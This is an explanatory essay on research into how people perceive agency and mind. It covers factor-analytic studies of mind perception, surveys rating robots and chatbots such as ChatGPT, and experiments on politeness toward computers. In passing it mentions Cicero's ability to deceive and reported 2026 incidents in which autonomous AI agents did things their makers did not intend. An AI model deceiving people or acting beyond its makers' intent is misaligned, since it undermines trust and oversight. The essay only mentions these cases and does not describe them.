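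The alternatives included SocialGNN, a neural network trained on these films, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google. Neither reached human accuracy or matched the pattern of people's answers. SocialGNN misjudged the relationship in every film where two agents pulled the same object towards different places, often classifying it as cooperation because the agents moved together. SIMPLE also had trouble with these tug-of-war films, getting 59% of the goals right compared with people's 76%.

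The comparison favours SIMPLE in some ways. The films came from a simulation of planning agents, and SIMPLE interprets them by running the same kind of simulation. It also receives the exact positions of the shapes, which a system working from video must first extract. Its agreement with people is therefore more interesting than its accuracy. The vision-language model in the comparison was a 2025 system that Google has since replaced.

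*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* tested eight vision-language models on the same reaching videos as the adults. In the animate version, people scored 75 out of 100. One model's score of 63 was not significantly different from theirs, but other models scored significantly lower, at 53, 41 and 37. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to understand goals, because a reach towards the same place fits the earlier videos just as well. The models may not share adults' preference for whole objects.

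Interpreting such films as people do also takes more than predicting goals. Grossman, Torabian and colleagues (2024), in *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes*, asked people to label 100 animations, first with keywords of their own and then from a list. The researchers used a language model only to measure how similar the labels were in meaning. The similarities between films depended most on the emotions people saw in them, less on how the shapes interacted, and least on mental states such as beliefs. SIMPLE infers goals, relationships and strengths, but not emotions.

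## Is perceived agency one scale or several?

People can work out which goal a circle is heading for without having an opinion about whether it can plan, remember or feel pain. Psychologists study these wider judgements by asking people to rate dogs, babies, robots and other entities on a list of capacities, then combining some of the ratings into an agency score. Combining them makes sense only if the capacities go together, so that entities rated high on planning are usually rated high on self-control too. Research teams have tested this and found anywhere from one to five dimensions.

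### How factor analysis works

Most of these teams used *factor analysis* or the related method of principal component analysis. Both start from the correlations between ratings. If entities with high ratings for fear nearly always have high ratings for hunger and pain too, one underlying score per entity, called a *factor*, can replace all three ratings with little loss of information. If ratings for self-control follow a different pattern, a second factor is necessary to represent them.

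A capacity's *loading* is its correlation with a factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variance in that capacity (how much entities differ on it) that the factor accounts for. For example, a factor accounts for 81% of the variance when the loading is 0.9 and 9% when it is 0.3.

The first factor accounts for as much of the total variance as any single factor can, and the second accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. Researchers then usually *rotate* the factors to make them easier to interpret. This is like turning the grid on a map, which changes the towns' coordinates but doesn't move the towns. Rotation changes how much variance each factor accounts for, but not their combined total.

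The researchers also decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. A factor called "agency" is a group of ratings that rise and fall together, and the name is the researchers' interpretation of what the ratings have in common.

### Thirteen characters, two dimensions

The names "agency" and "experience" come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which reports an online survey about 13 characters: a frog, a pet dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, the respondent, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

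Each version of the survey dealt with one of 18 capacities, such as feeling afraid. Respondents saw the characters in pairs and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of it. The researchers averaged the comparisons from 2,399 completed surveys to give each character a score for each capacity, then correlated the capacities across the 13 characters.

They found two factors. *Experience* covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. *Agency* covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some capacities belonged clearly to one factor. Hunger loaded 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and the loadings for self-control were almost exactly the reverse. Others, such as thought, loaded heavily on both factors (0.68 on experience and 0.73 on agency).

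Adult humans scored high on both factors. God scored high on agency but low on experience. The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, and the dog also scored higher on experience than on agency. The robot scored very low on experience but in the middle on agency, about level with the five-year-old girl. The frog and the fetus scored close to 0 on agency. Respondents only compared characters with one another, and Gray and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A score near 0 therefore means that people saw less agency in a character than in most of the others, not that they saw none.

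Respondents also judged characters with more agency to be more deserving of punishment if they had caused a death, and characters with more experience to be more painful to harm. The first result is partly circular, because one of the capacities that make up agency is "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing".

Before rotation, the first factor accounted for 88% of the variance and the second for only 8%, so the characters differed mostly in how much mind people saw in them overall. The published loadings imply that after rotation, experience and agency each accounted for about 48% of the variance. The same ratings can therefore be described as one large dimension and one small one, or as two of about equal size.

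Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey with 248 people and found much the same two dimensions, which accounted for 42% and 39% of the variance. They contrast these figures with the original 88% and 8%, but the apparent discrepancy arises because their figures were calculated after rotation and the original ones before it.

### The choice of entities matters

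Correlations across entities depend on which entities are in the survey. These invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how much.

| Entity | Self-control | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 1 | 4 |
| Dog | 3 | 7 |
| Chimpanzee | 5 | 8 |
| Child | 6 | 9 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 |
| Robot | 6 | 0 |
| God | 10 | 2 |

The correlation between the two capacities depends on which entities are included, even when the ratings of each entity stay the same. Across the five people and animals, the capacities correlate at 0.93, and a researcher could reasonably treat them as one dimension. Adding the robot and God lowers the correlation to 0.06, which suggests two dimensions. Then adding a rock, a chair and a spoon, all rated 0 on both capacities, raises it to 0.51.

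The real survey included a robot and God, but also a dead woman and a fetus, both of which scored low on both factors. Its factor loadings imply a correlation of about 0.47 between self-control and fear.

### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues accept that agency and experience describe how people compare different beings, but doubt that the two factors describe how people think a mind is organised. In the 2007 survey, one person might compare all the characters for joy while another compared them all for pain. If both ranked the characters in the same order, the two capacities would correlate, even if neither person thought joy and pain were related.

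They therefore had each participant rate one entity on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot, which the researchers chose because people disagree about what each can do. The analysis could then show which capacities people tended to grant together.

Three factors emerged, named body, heart and mind. Each combines some capacities for feeling or sensing with some for acting. The same factors emerged in three further studies, one of which covered 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human.

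| Factor | Feeling and sensing | Acting and controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Body | hunger, pain, tiredness | having free will |
| Heart | embarrassment, pride, guilt | telling right from wrong, self-restraint |
| Mind | seeing, hearing, sensing temperature | working toward a goal, making choices |

In this analysis, the capacities that people might call agency don't form a group of their own. Self-restraint is grouped with guilt, working toward a goal with seeing, and free will with hunger. The result for free will surprised the researchers, who suspect that people took the term to mean starting to act without an outside cause, much like the self-propulsion that makes moving shapes look alive. "Having intentions" was spread across all three factors.

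The longer list of capacities could have produced the extra factor, so the team also had 549 people compare the 13 original characters in pairs on the new list of 40 capacities. They found two dimensions, which roughly matched agency and experience. The number of dimensions therefore depended mainly on whether people compared many characters on one capacity or rated one character on many capacities.

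However, the three factors also reflect differences between the beetle and the robot, not just which capacities people link within one entity, because the main analysis of the first study pooled the ratings of both. "Doing computations" loaded −0.73 on the body factor, probably because robots compute and don't get hungry, while beetles do the opposite. The researchers had planned to analyse the two entities separately, but decided that this would miss important differences between them. When they did run separate analyses, the most reliable result was a division between emotion and perception, which supports only part of the three-way structure.

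### Moral control and dealing with the world

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objects that the 2007 agency factor combined different kinds of capacity from the start. Planning and self-control are plainly about acting, but memory and recognising emotions are less obviously so. He compiled a broader list of 28 capacities and had each student rate one of 16 agents on them, including a rabbit, a city council and "the most advanced robot in 2050". He analysed 148 of the responses.

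He also found three dimensions. *Affect* covers hunger, pain and emotions, and resembles experience. *Moral and Mental Regulation* covers values, obligations, deliberation and planning, while *Reality Interaction* covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. The old agency factor is split between the last two. Those two still had a correlation of 0.42 when the analysis allowed the dimensions to correlate.

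His rating scale ran from "Definitely NOT true" to "Definitely true", so a middle score may only mean that the rater was unsure, as with the turning dot.

Malle shows how much the number of dimensions can depend on the rule for counting them. Each dimension has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much variance it accounts for. A dimension with an eigenvalue of 2 accounts for as much variance as two capacities contribute. One common rule is to keep every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. Malle prefers *parallel analysis*, in which a computer shuffles the ratings hundreds of times to destroy any real connection between capacities, and the researcher keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the shuffled data.

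In one study, he asked people which capacities they would want a home robot to have. The simpler rules suggested between 6 and 13 dimensions, and parallel analysis suggested three or four. In a later, similar study, parallel analysis suggested three, but he couldn't interpret them and settled on five. These five split positive feelings from negative ones, and moral thinking from understanding other people. The five-dimension result is more tentative than the three dimensions because it depended on his judgement of what was interpretable. It also concerns what people want from robots, which may differ from what they think robots have.

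### The case for a single dimension

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue that one dimension is enough to describe how people perceive minds. Most of their studies used 40 entities and the last used 43, split roughly equally among humans, animals and other things, such as a rock, a virus, Google and God. Every student rated every entity on every capacity. In each of the four studies, a single dimension accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance, with entities such as a rock at the bottom and an adult human near the top.

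The team used nine different methods to decide how many dimensions to keep, and repeated each one on 500 random resamples of the participants. All nine methods favoured one dimension in two of the studies, and eight did in the other two. The result was the same whether students rated one entity on every capacity before moving to the next, or rated all the entities on one capacity at a time.

That last result need not contradict Weisman and colleagues' finding that the task mattered. Tzelios and colleagues averaged the ratings over participants before counting dimensions, whichever order the students had used. Both versions therefore measured how capacities vary from one entity to another, as the 2007 survey did, and could not show which capacities a particular student tended to grant together.

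Two features of the study also made a second dimension harder to find. It included many things with almost no mental capacities, which raise the correlations just as the rock, chair and spoon did above. It also used only six to nine capacities at a time, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A dimension that accounts for 8% of the variance has an eigenvalue of 1.44 when there are 18 capacities, which passes the common rule, but only 0.48 when there are six, which does not.

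The second dimension seems to have been present but small. *Expanding the Mind Club*, an earlier conference abstract by Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau that seems to cover the same data, reports that forcing the analysis to produce two factors gave a rough match to agency and experience. However, the second factor had an eigenvalue below 1, and the fit was poor.

The 2007 survey might also fail some of the stricter tests. One of the nine methods, the "broken stick", compares each dimension's share of the variance with the average size of the matching piece, ranked by length, of a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are capacities. With 18 capacities, the second-longest piece would average about 14% of the stick. The survey's second factor explained 8% of the variance, so it would not count.

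So the two teams may disagree less about the ratings than about how large a second dimension has to be to matter. Even a small one can be important, because the overall amount of mind separates a rock from an adult but can't capture how God and a baby differ. That contrast made agency and experience useful for studying moral judgement.

None of this shows that people think minds come in degrees. Averages can hide a split among students, as they can among infants, and a fish might get a middling rating only because it seemed a less typical example of something with a mind.

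### Putting the items in order

*Rasch scaling*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, takes a different approach. It is easiest to understand from a school test, where pupils who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones too. In a survey about agency, a "hard" item is one that people rarely grant. In its simplest form, for items with a yes-or-no answer, the model is:

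P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)))

Here A is how much agency the respondent sees in the entity, and D is how hard the item is to grant. When A and D are equal, the respondent has a 50% chance of saying yes. The chance rises to 73% when A is one unit higher than D, and to 88% when A is two units higher.

This assumes that the items come in the same order of difficulty for every entity. The invented ratings above violate that assumption, because in them fear is easier to grant than self-control for a frog but harder for a robot. A list of capacities might therefore form a good Rasch scale for robots but not for robots and animals together. The HRI Scale Database's *Anthropomorphism Rasch* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, describes such a scale for robots. The scale treats anthropomorphism as one dimension and orders every humanlike characteristic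 by how likely people are to ascribe it to robots, not to animals such as frogs.

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gregory Trafton and colleagues published a Perceived Agency Scale, with items ranging from those people easily grant to those they rarely grant. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale*, they define perceived agency as the impression that an entity's own thoughts and feelings drive its actions more than the external environment does. Respondents judge, among other things, whether the entity "has goals", "can create new goals" and "can adapt to different situations", and how well it would act in a local theatre production or plan, cook and host a dinner party.

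The definition does not fit easily with research on goal attribution, in which a circle seems to have a goal partly because it responds to the walls around it. The two are compatible if "driven by the environment" means pushed or triggered by it, and the item about adapting suggests that the developers meant something like this.

Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, give a similar definition, modeled on Dennett's account. They add that, for a robot, agency means nobody has programmed it to behave in a specific way in a specific situation. Dennett doesn't require this, and the chess-playing computer in his example follows its program.

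The items also equate having more agency with being more like a versatile, sociable adult. A wolf has goals and acts with purpose, but it could not get a high score because it lacks human social skills. The scale is better suited to comparing robots, although the cooking item would also lower the score of a chatbot that could plan a whole menu but not cook it.

The newer scale overlaps only partly with the 2007 agency factor. Both include goals and communication, and the newer item "treats others as if they had a mind" is fairly close to the older one on recognising emotions. But the older factor also includes self-control, memory and morality, which have no direct counterparts in the newer scale, while the newer scale has items on adaptability and the range of tasks an entity can perform. A well-behaved robot that has a good memory but can do only one job might score higher on the older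 measure than on the newer one, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

Even similar questions about agency may give different results. Frazier and colleagues showed 122 people a video of a robot that either followed or broke a social norm, for example by joining the end of a queue or cutting into it. On seven-point scales, viewers rated the polite robot as acting more intentionally (6.14 against 5.41) and being more aware of what it was doing (5.83 against 4.88). The difference in ratings of how much it wanted to act that way was smaller (5.41 against 5.03) and not significant. With a sample of this size, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that people judge wanting separately from intention and awareness.

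### Which findings survive a change of method?

| Study | What each participant did | Capacities | Entities | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | compared pairs of entities on one capacity | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, supplementary study | compared pairs of entities on one capacity | 40 | 13 | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, fourth study | rated one entity on every capacity | 40 | 21 | 3 |
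| Malle, first study | rated one entity on every capacity | 28 | 16 | 3 |
| Tzelios and colleagues, last study | rated every entity on every capacity | 6 | 43 | 1 |

The number of dimensions that studies find depends on the task, the entities being judged and the rule for counting dimensions. The most robust finding is that people separate bodily feelings from thinking and control. This division appears even when nobody asks about specific capacities. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, had people rate entities on scales between opposite descriptions, and found dimensions of emotion and intelligence that corresponded to experience and agency. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* reports that when US adults judged the minds of infants and children, bodily sensation separated from cognition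 and control in every version of the analysis. It also cites evidence of a similar division in other cultures.

The evidence that agency is a single thing is much weaker. Moral capacities in particular tend to separate from the others, sometimes even when researchers use the original items. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated a robot on nearly all the capacities from 2007. The first experiment produced three factors, one of which combined morality with understanding emotions. When the researchers set the analysis to find two factors, the result was agency and experience.

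A high agency score is hard to interpret without knowing which items produced it. People might give a robot a higher score because it seems to have goals of its own, or because it seems polite and remembers their names. Only the first reason involves goal attribution, so a researcher who wants to measure goal attribution would do better to ask about goals directly.

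## How much agency do people report seeing in robots and chatbots?

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured agency with two questions adapted from the 2007 survey. One was "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" and the other was about the extent of its self-control. Participants answered from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and the agency score was the average of the two answers. The experience score was calculated the same way from two questions about physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

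The 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each saw 13 of 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, so nearly 500 people rated each entity. Fourteen of the entities were AI systems, and the other 12 ranged from a plate to an adult human.

A rock averaged 4 for agency and an adult human averaged 94. All the AI systems fell between 22 and 39, a narrow range for things as different as a robot puppy and a self-driving car. In the table, "about level" means the difference was not statistically significant.

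| AI system | What it is | Agency among the AI systems | Agency beside other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy | highest (39.42) | about level with a toddler and a chicken |
| Full Self-Driving car | a Tesla that drives itself under supervision | in the top group | about level with a chicken |
| AgentGPT | a program that splits a task into steps and carries them out | above ChatGPT | about level with a chicken |
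| ChatGPT | a general chatbot | near the middle | above a hard drive, below a chicken |
| Roomba | a robot vacuum cleaner | in the bottom group | above a hard drive, below a chicken |
| Jennie | a robot puppy for companionship | lowest (21.85) | slightly above a hard drive |

Ladak and colleagues say in their abstract that the AI systems scored between inanimate objects and ants, and elsewhere that the highest-scoring system reached the level of a chicken. Both are true because the ant scored higher than the chicken. The ant evidently scored higher than the toddler too, since Cicero scored about the same as the toddler but clearly below the ant.

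A rating of "less agency than an ant" is less dismissive than it sounds, because self-control made up half the score. Toddlers pursue goals all day but have little self-control. The descriptions may also have raised the ant's rating. Participants read that ants build nests and defend their colony, and that toddlers walk and talk in simple sentences.

Descriptions probably mattered even more for the AI systems, because participants were unfamiliar with several of them. Someone who has never heard of Cicero must judge it almost entirely from the statement that it can negotiate, cooperate and deceive. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that people might have answered differently if they had interacted with the systems.

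Participants saw hardly any capacity for pain or pleasure in the AI systems. Roomba averaged 4.86 for experience, barely more than a plate (3.64), and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Jennie, the robot puppy, scored highest of the AI systems for experience at 16.87, still far below an ant, but lowest for agency. A lifelike body and a comforting purpose may lead people to credit a machine with some feeling, but apparently not with the ability to plan. *Beyond human-likeness*, which reports a single score for mind, found that people attributed more mind to more humanlike agents, and that how social an agent seemed may have mattered at least as much. Jennie's scores suggest that such cues can affect experience and agency quite differently, which a single score would not show.

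Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. The answers ranked the entities in yet another order. The Tesla scored 54.58, about level with a chimpanzee. Cicero, which rated highest for agency, scored above only Roomba and AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Among the AI systems, rated agency and rated experience together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in these moral ratings. The researchers suggest that the harm a system could do also matters, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't.

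### Two-thirds or one in ten?

Results from other surveys about ChatGPT seem to differ widely. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of the 300 US residents whom Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness. But Ladak and colleagues cite a 2023 national survey in which only 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient. That survey was part of a series that Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

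Both figures are about experience, so neither measures how much agency people see in ChatGPT. They also conflict less than they seem to.

Most of the difference probably comes from the answer scale. Colombatto and Fleming's respondents could choose any point from "not at all" to "very much", and the two-thirds are those who chose anything above "not at all". *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) gives their median rating as only 16 out of 100. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT almost certainly feels nothing, but hesitates to say "not at all", counts towards the two-thirds but would probably answer no to a yes-or-no question.

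Anthis and colleagues also asked whether *any* existing AI was sentient, and let people answer "not sure". In spring 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. A journalist could accurately report either that fewer than one in five Americans think some AI is already sentient or that 58% don't rule it out. The 58% is not far from Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds.

The surveys also measured slightly different things. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, while Colombatto and Fleming used consciousness to mean subjective experience of any kind. A person could suspect that ChatGPT has some dim awareness of the words it processes and still doubt that it can suffer.

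An average on a 0–100 scale can be just as misleading as a headline percentage. The people who answered the sentience question in spring 2023 also rated how far AI systems have feelings, and the average was 36.5. If everyone who said no to sentience had put the slider at 0, everyone who was unsure at 50, and everyone who said yes at 100, the average would have been 38.3. Nobody knows whether respondents used the slider this way, but an average in the thirties doesn't show that anyone thinks AI systems have a third of a person's feelings.

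When Anthis and colleagues asked people specifically about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the average rating for having feelings was 31.9. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience about the same as a rock's. It is also unclear why the two results differ so much.

Much of this difference may come from what else participants were asked to rate. Ladak's participants used the same scale for objects, animals and people. Someone who has just given a plate 0 and a cat 90 for pain has a fairly clear idea of what a 30 would mean and little reason to give it to a chatbot. The respondents who gave large language models 31.9 had no such reference points in the question. People may also attribute "having feelings" more readily than pain. The samples differed too. Ladak and colleagues recruited through one online platform,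 while Anthis and colleagues used several survey panels and weighted the answers to match the population. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The date of the survey seems to explain less. Anthis and colleagues asked the same questions in late 2021 and again in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The average rating of AI systems for having feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5, and for thinking analytically from 62.7 to 67.1. Both increases were statistically significant but small compared with the differences between surveys. The proportion who thought that some AI was sentient did not change significantly, and neither did ratings of whether the average AI has intentions (about 4 out of 10). Chatbots have become far more capable since 2023, so we can't tell from these figures how people would rate current ones.

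### Thinking without goals of its own

Ratings of ChatGPT's agency also appear to conflict. In Stone's (2025) *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, 529 people rated ChatGPT higher than infants, animals and robots, but not higher than adults, on a factor called Thinking. In Ladak's survey, ChatGPT scored below a chicken for agency.

These results are consistent with each other if people distinguish thinking from pursuing goals. A dog scratches at the door without being prompted because it wants to go out. ChatGPT can explain a tax form, which a dog can't, but it normally does nothing until someone types a question. ChatGPT will therefore score higher than the dog on measures of thinking, but it may score lower on measures of planning and self-control.

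The answers about large language models that Anthis and colleagues collected in mid-2023 show the same tendency. All of these ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Capacity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| thinking analytically | 57.7 |
| being rational | 48.0 |
| controlling themselves | 45.0 |
| seeking power | 44.1 |
| having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| deciding their own goals | 41.6 |
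| experiencing emotions | 32.7 |
| having feelings | 31.9 |

People rated analytical thinking 16 points higher than the ability to decide on goals. The ratings in between are harder to interpret. For example, seeking power scored very slightly higher than having motivations, which is odd because something that seeks power presumably has at least one motivation. This may just be because many respondents had no firm view and stayed near the middle of the scale for all of these questions.

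Earlier surveys also differed in how they ranked machines against animals. The sociable robot in the 2007 survey scored well above a frog for agency. In a later survey by Oliver Jacobs and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues describe, all eight machines scored below a frog, including the voice assistant Alexa and the humanoid robot Sophia. The surveys used different machines, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they are a good reason not to read much into a claim that people see a chatbot as equal to a particular animal.

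### What changes the ratings?

Seeing what a chatbot can do tends to raise people's ratings of its agency and experience. In one experiment in *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (Jacobs and colleagues, March 2023), people rated ChatGPT higher on both after seeing three short prompts with its replies. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reported four later experiments with ChatGPT and other chatbots.

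In *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), an account republished on the website QOSHE, one of the researchers says that reading selected chatbot replies sometimes raised the ratings more than using the chatbot did. Many people who used it asked plain factual questions, as they might with a search engine. The selected replies showed more humour and creativity.

Some of the increase might come from the procedure. If researchers ask for a rating, show an impressive demonstration and then ask again, participants can easily guess which way their answers are expected to move. In a related experiment, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people also rated *their own* agency and experience higher after reading a language model's responses, so a higher second rating need not reflect anything they learned about the chatbot. However,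 the same people came to see agency and experience as less uniquely human, which is harder to explain by a general tendency to give higher ratings the second time.

People who use chatbots more tend to see more mind in them. Colombatto and Fleming found this for consciousness, and Jacobs and colleagues found it for mind in general. Using a chatbot might make it seem more like a mind, or people who see a mind in it might enjoy talking to it more. The exposure experiments support the first explanation, but they tested only a few minutes of use. Longer use might have a different effect, since regular users may also become familiar with a chatbot's mistakes.

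Jacobs found in *Artificial minds and real beliefs* that lonelier people attributed more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and that the effect on experience depended on how much they had used the models. This makes sense if lonely people are looking for company, since they would find a companion's care more comforting than its ability to plan.

How an AI is described also affects how much agency people see in it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Either description raised ratings of the AI's autonomy, sentience and mind. Describing it as sentient had the larger effect on ratings of mind, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI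 in general seem threatening.

After reading a description of the AI, people inferred autonomy from sentience more readily than sentience from autonomy. They may have been reasoning from familiar cases. Animals that feel also decide where to go, but a dishwasher runs by itself and feels nothing. Perceived autonomy isn't the same as rated agency, but the two are similar enough that a story about a chatbot's feelings might raise its agency score in a survey without giving anyone a reason to think it can plan.

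In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested descriptions of language models based partly on Dennett's stances. They showed people without AI expertise a video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as useful tools, or as companions. Others saw no video. All 470 participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

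| Video | Average rating across all 40 capacities |
|---|---|
| None | 2.89 |
| Machines | 2.80 |
| Tools | 2.90 |
| Companions | 3.37 |

Only the companion video made a clear difference. Its narrator likened talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", so some participants may simply have accepted what they were told about caring. But the increase was about as large for capacities such as remembering things and working toward a goal as it was for emotions.

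The machine video hardly changed anything, even though it explained that the system works by predicting words. Perhaps people had already assumed something similar, or perhaps they don't think a mechanical explanation rules out knowing and remembering. Knowing, remembering and the other capacities in Weisman and colleagues' "mind" group averaged 4.68, compared with 1.66 for the "body" group.

Stone also gave people a news story that described language models in either humanlike or computational terms, and found no effect of the wording. The companion video was probably a stronger message than a change of metaphor. A journalist's choice of verb may therefore have little influence on what readers think a chatbot can do.

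A chatbot's own wording may have more influence. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that has this effect. But the same cue made the model seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. Some people may see an expression of doubt as a sign of an inner life, while others may see it as a trick.

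*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an economic game in which participants could earn more by "harming" an AI. The AI's explicit claim to be sentient had a limited effect on whether people believed it was.

### Do people trust a chatbot more if they see a mind in it?

When the University of Waterloo announced the 2024 survey, it warned that people who believed AI was conscious might trust it too much. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, then tested whether people who see more consciousness in a language model also trust it more. They asked 410 people to rate a language model for consciousness and other mental states, then to make a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing advice from a language model.

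People who rated the model as more intelligent, meaning better able to reason and plan, were much more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience took less of its advice. The researchers also found strong evidence against a positive correlation between seeing the model as conscious and following its advice.

This is evidence against the idea that any kind of anthropomorphism increases trust. Its implications for agency are less clear, because the intelligence ratings included both planning, which is part of most agency scores, and reasoning, which need not involve any goals. People rely on a pocket calculator without thinking that it is trying to do anything, and they might rely on a chatbot in the same way. Believing that a chatbot has its own goals could even make people more suspicious of it, as the threat ratings in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments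 suggest.

The study also didn't manipulate what people thought of the model. Someone who has had good answers from chatbots would probably rate one as intelligent and take its advice, even if neither caused the other. A stronger test would first change people's ratings, perhaps with something like the companion video, and then see whether they accepted more advice.

### Systems that act by themselves

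Almost all of these ratings are of chatbots that answer questions or machines that people know from a picture and a short description. AI agents that use tools, such as those that browse websites or run programs, are a more obvious test of rated agency because they can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

None of these studies measured how people rate a tool-using agent after working alongside it. The closest evidence is from Ladak's survey, where people rated AgentGPT slightly higher than ChatGPT for agency. It is perhaps surprising that AgentGPT didn't score higher, because people had just read that it "can achieve complex goals", and one of the two agency questions asked whether it could work towards goals.

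None of these surveys took place after the widely reported incidents with autonomous AI agents in the summer of 2026. Pauketat and colleagues' results suggest that such news made AI seem more threatening and somewhat more autonomous, with less effect on whether people think it can feel. But their participants read about an imaginary AI, and people may react differently to a real one that has done something its makers did not intend.

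## When people treat a machine as an agent, do they believe it is one?

People's behavior with a machine can suggest something different from what they say about machines in surveys. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. A user who mentioned her mother might be prompted to say more about her family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few lines with it and then asked him to leave the room.

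She knew she was typing to a program. Perhaps it felt for a moment as though something was listening. But she may also have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it when they write in a diary, which they don't believe is an agent.

### Polite to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people follow social rules, such as politeness, with computers. A guest will usually give a kinder opinion of the soup to the cook who made it than to someone else. Reeves and Nass (1996) report that people are polite to computers in the same way, and rate a computer more favourably when that same computer asks for the rating.

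*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original 1994 experiment based on the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA). Each student sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the proportion of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The instructions claimed that the program chose facts to suit what the student already knew, but everyone saw the same ones. After a 12-question test, every student was told that eight answers were correct. The screen also displayed praise for the computer's teaching, which made it obvious what a polite reviewer would say.

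The students then rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair". Some did this on the computer they had been using, and others on an identical one in the next room. The program had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". Even so, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. They also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. In Marketplace's *Minding your p’s and q’s with your laptop* (2010), Nass said people follow social rules with computers even though they deny it.

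Each group had only ten students. With groups that small, a difference is significant only if it is nearly a full standard deviation, so a significant result would exaggerate any smaller true effect. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups averaged 5.7. Her result does not rule out a politeness effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation, compared with around 1.6 in the original experiment.

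Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. She also mentions the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected and so were polite on both machines. Both of her groups gave ratings about as high as the polite group's in 1994, which fits this second explanation. But ratings from Dutch students in 2022 and Californian students three decades earlier are hard to compare.

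A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, but people aged 43 to 51 still do. It attributes the difference to familiarity. But the older group has also used computers for decades, so the difference may depend on how familiar computers were when each group was growing up.

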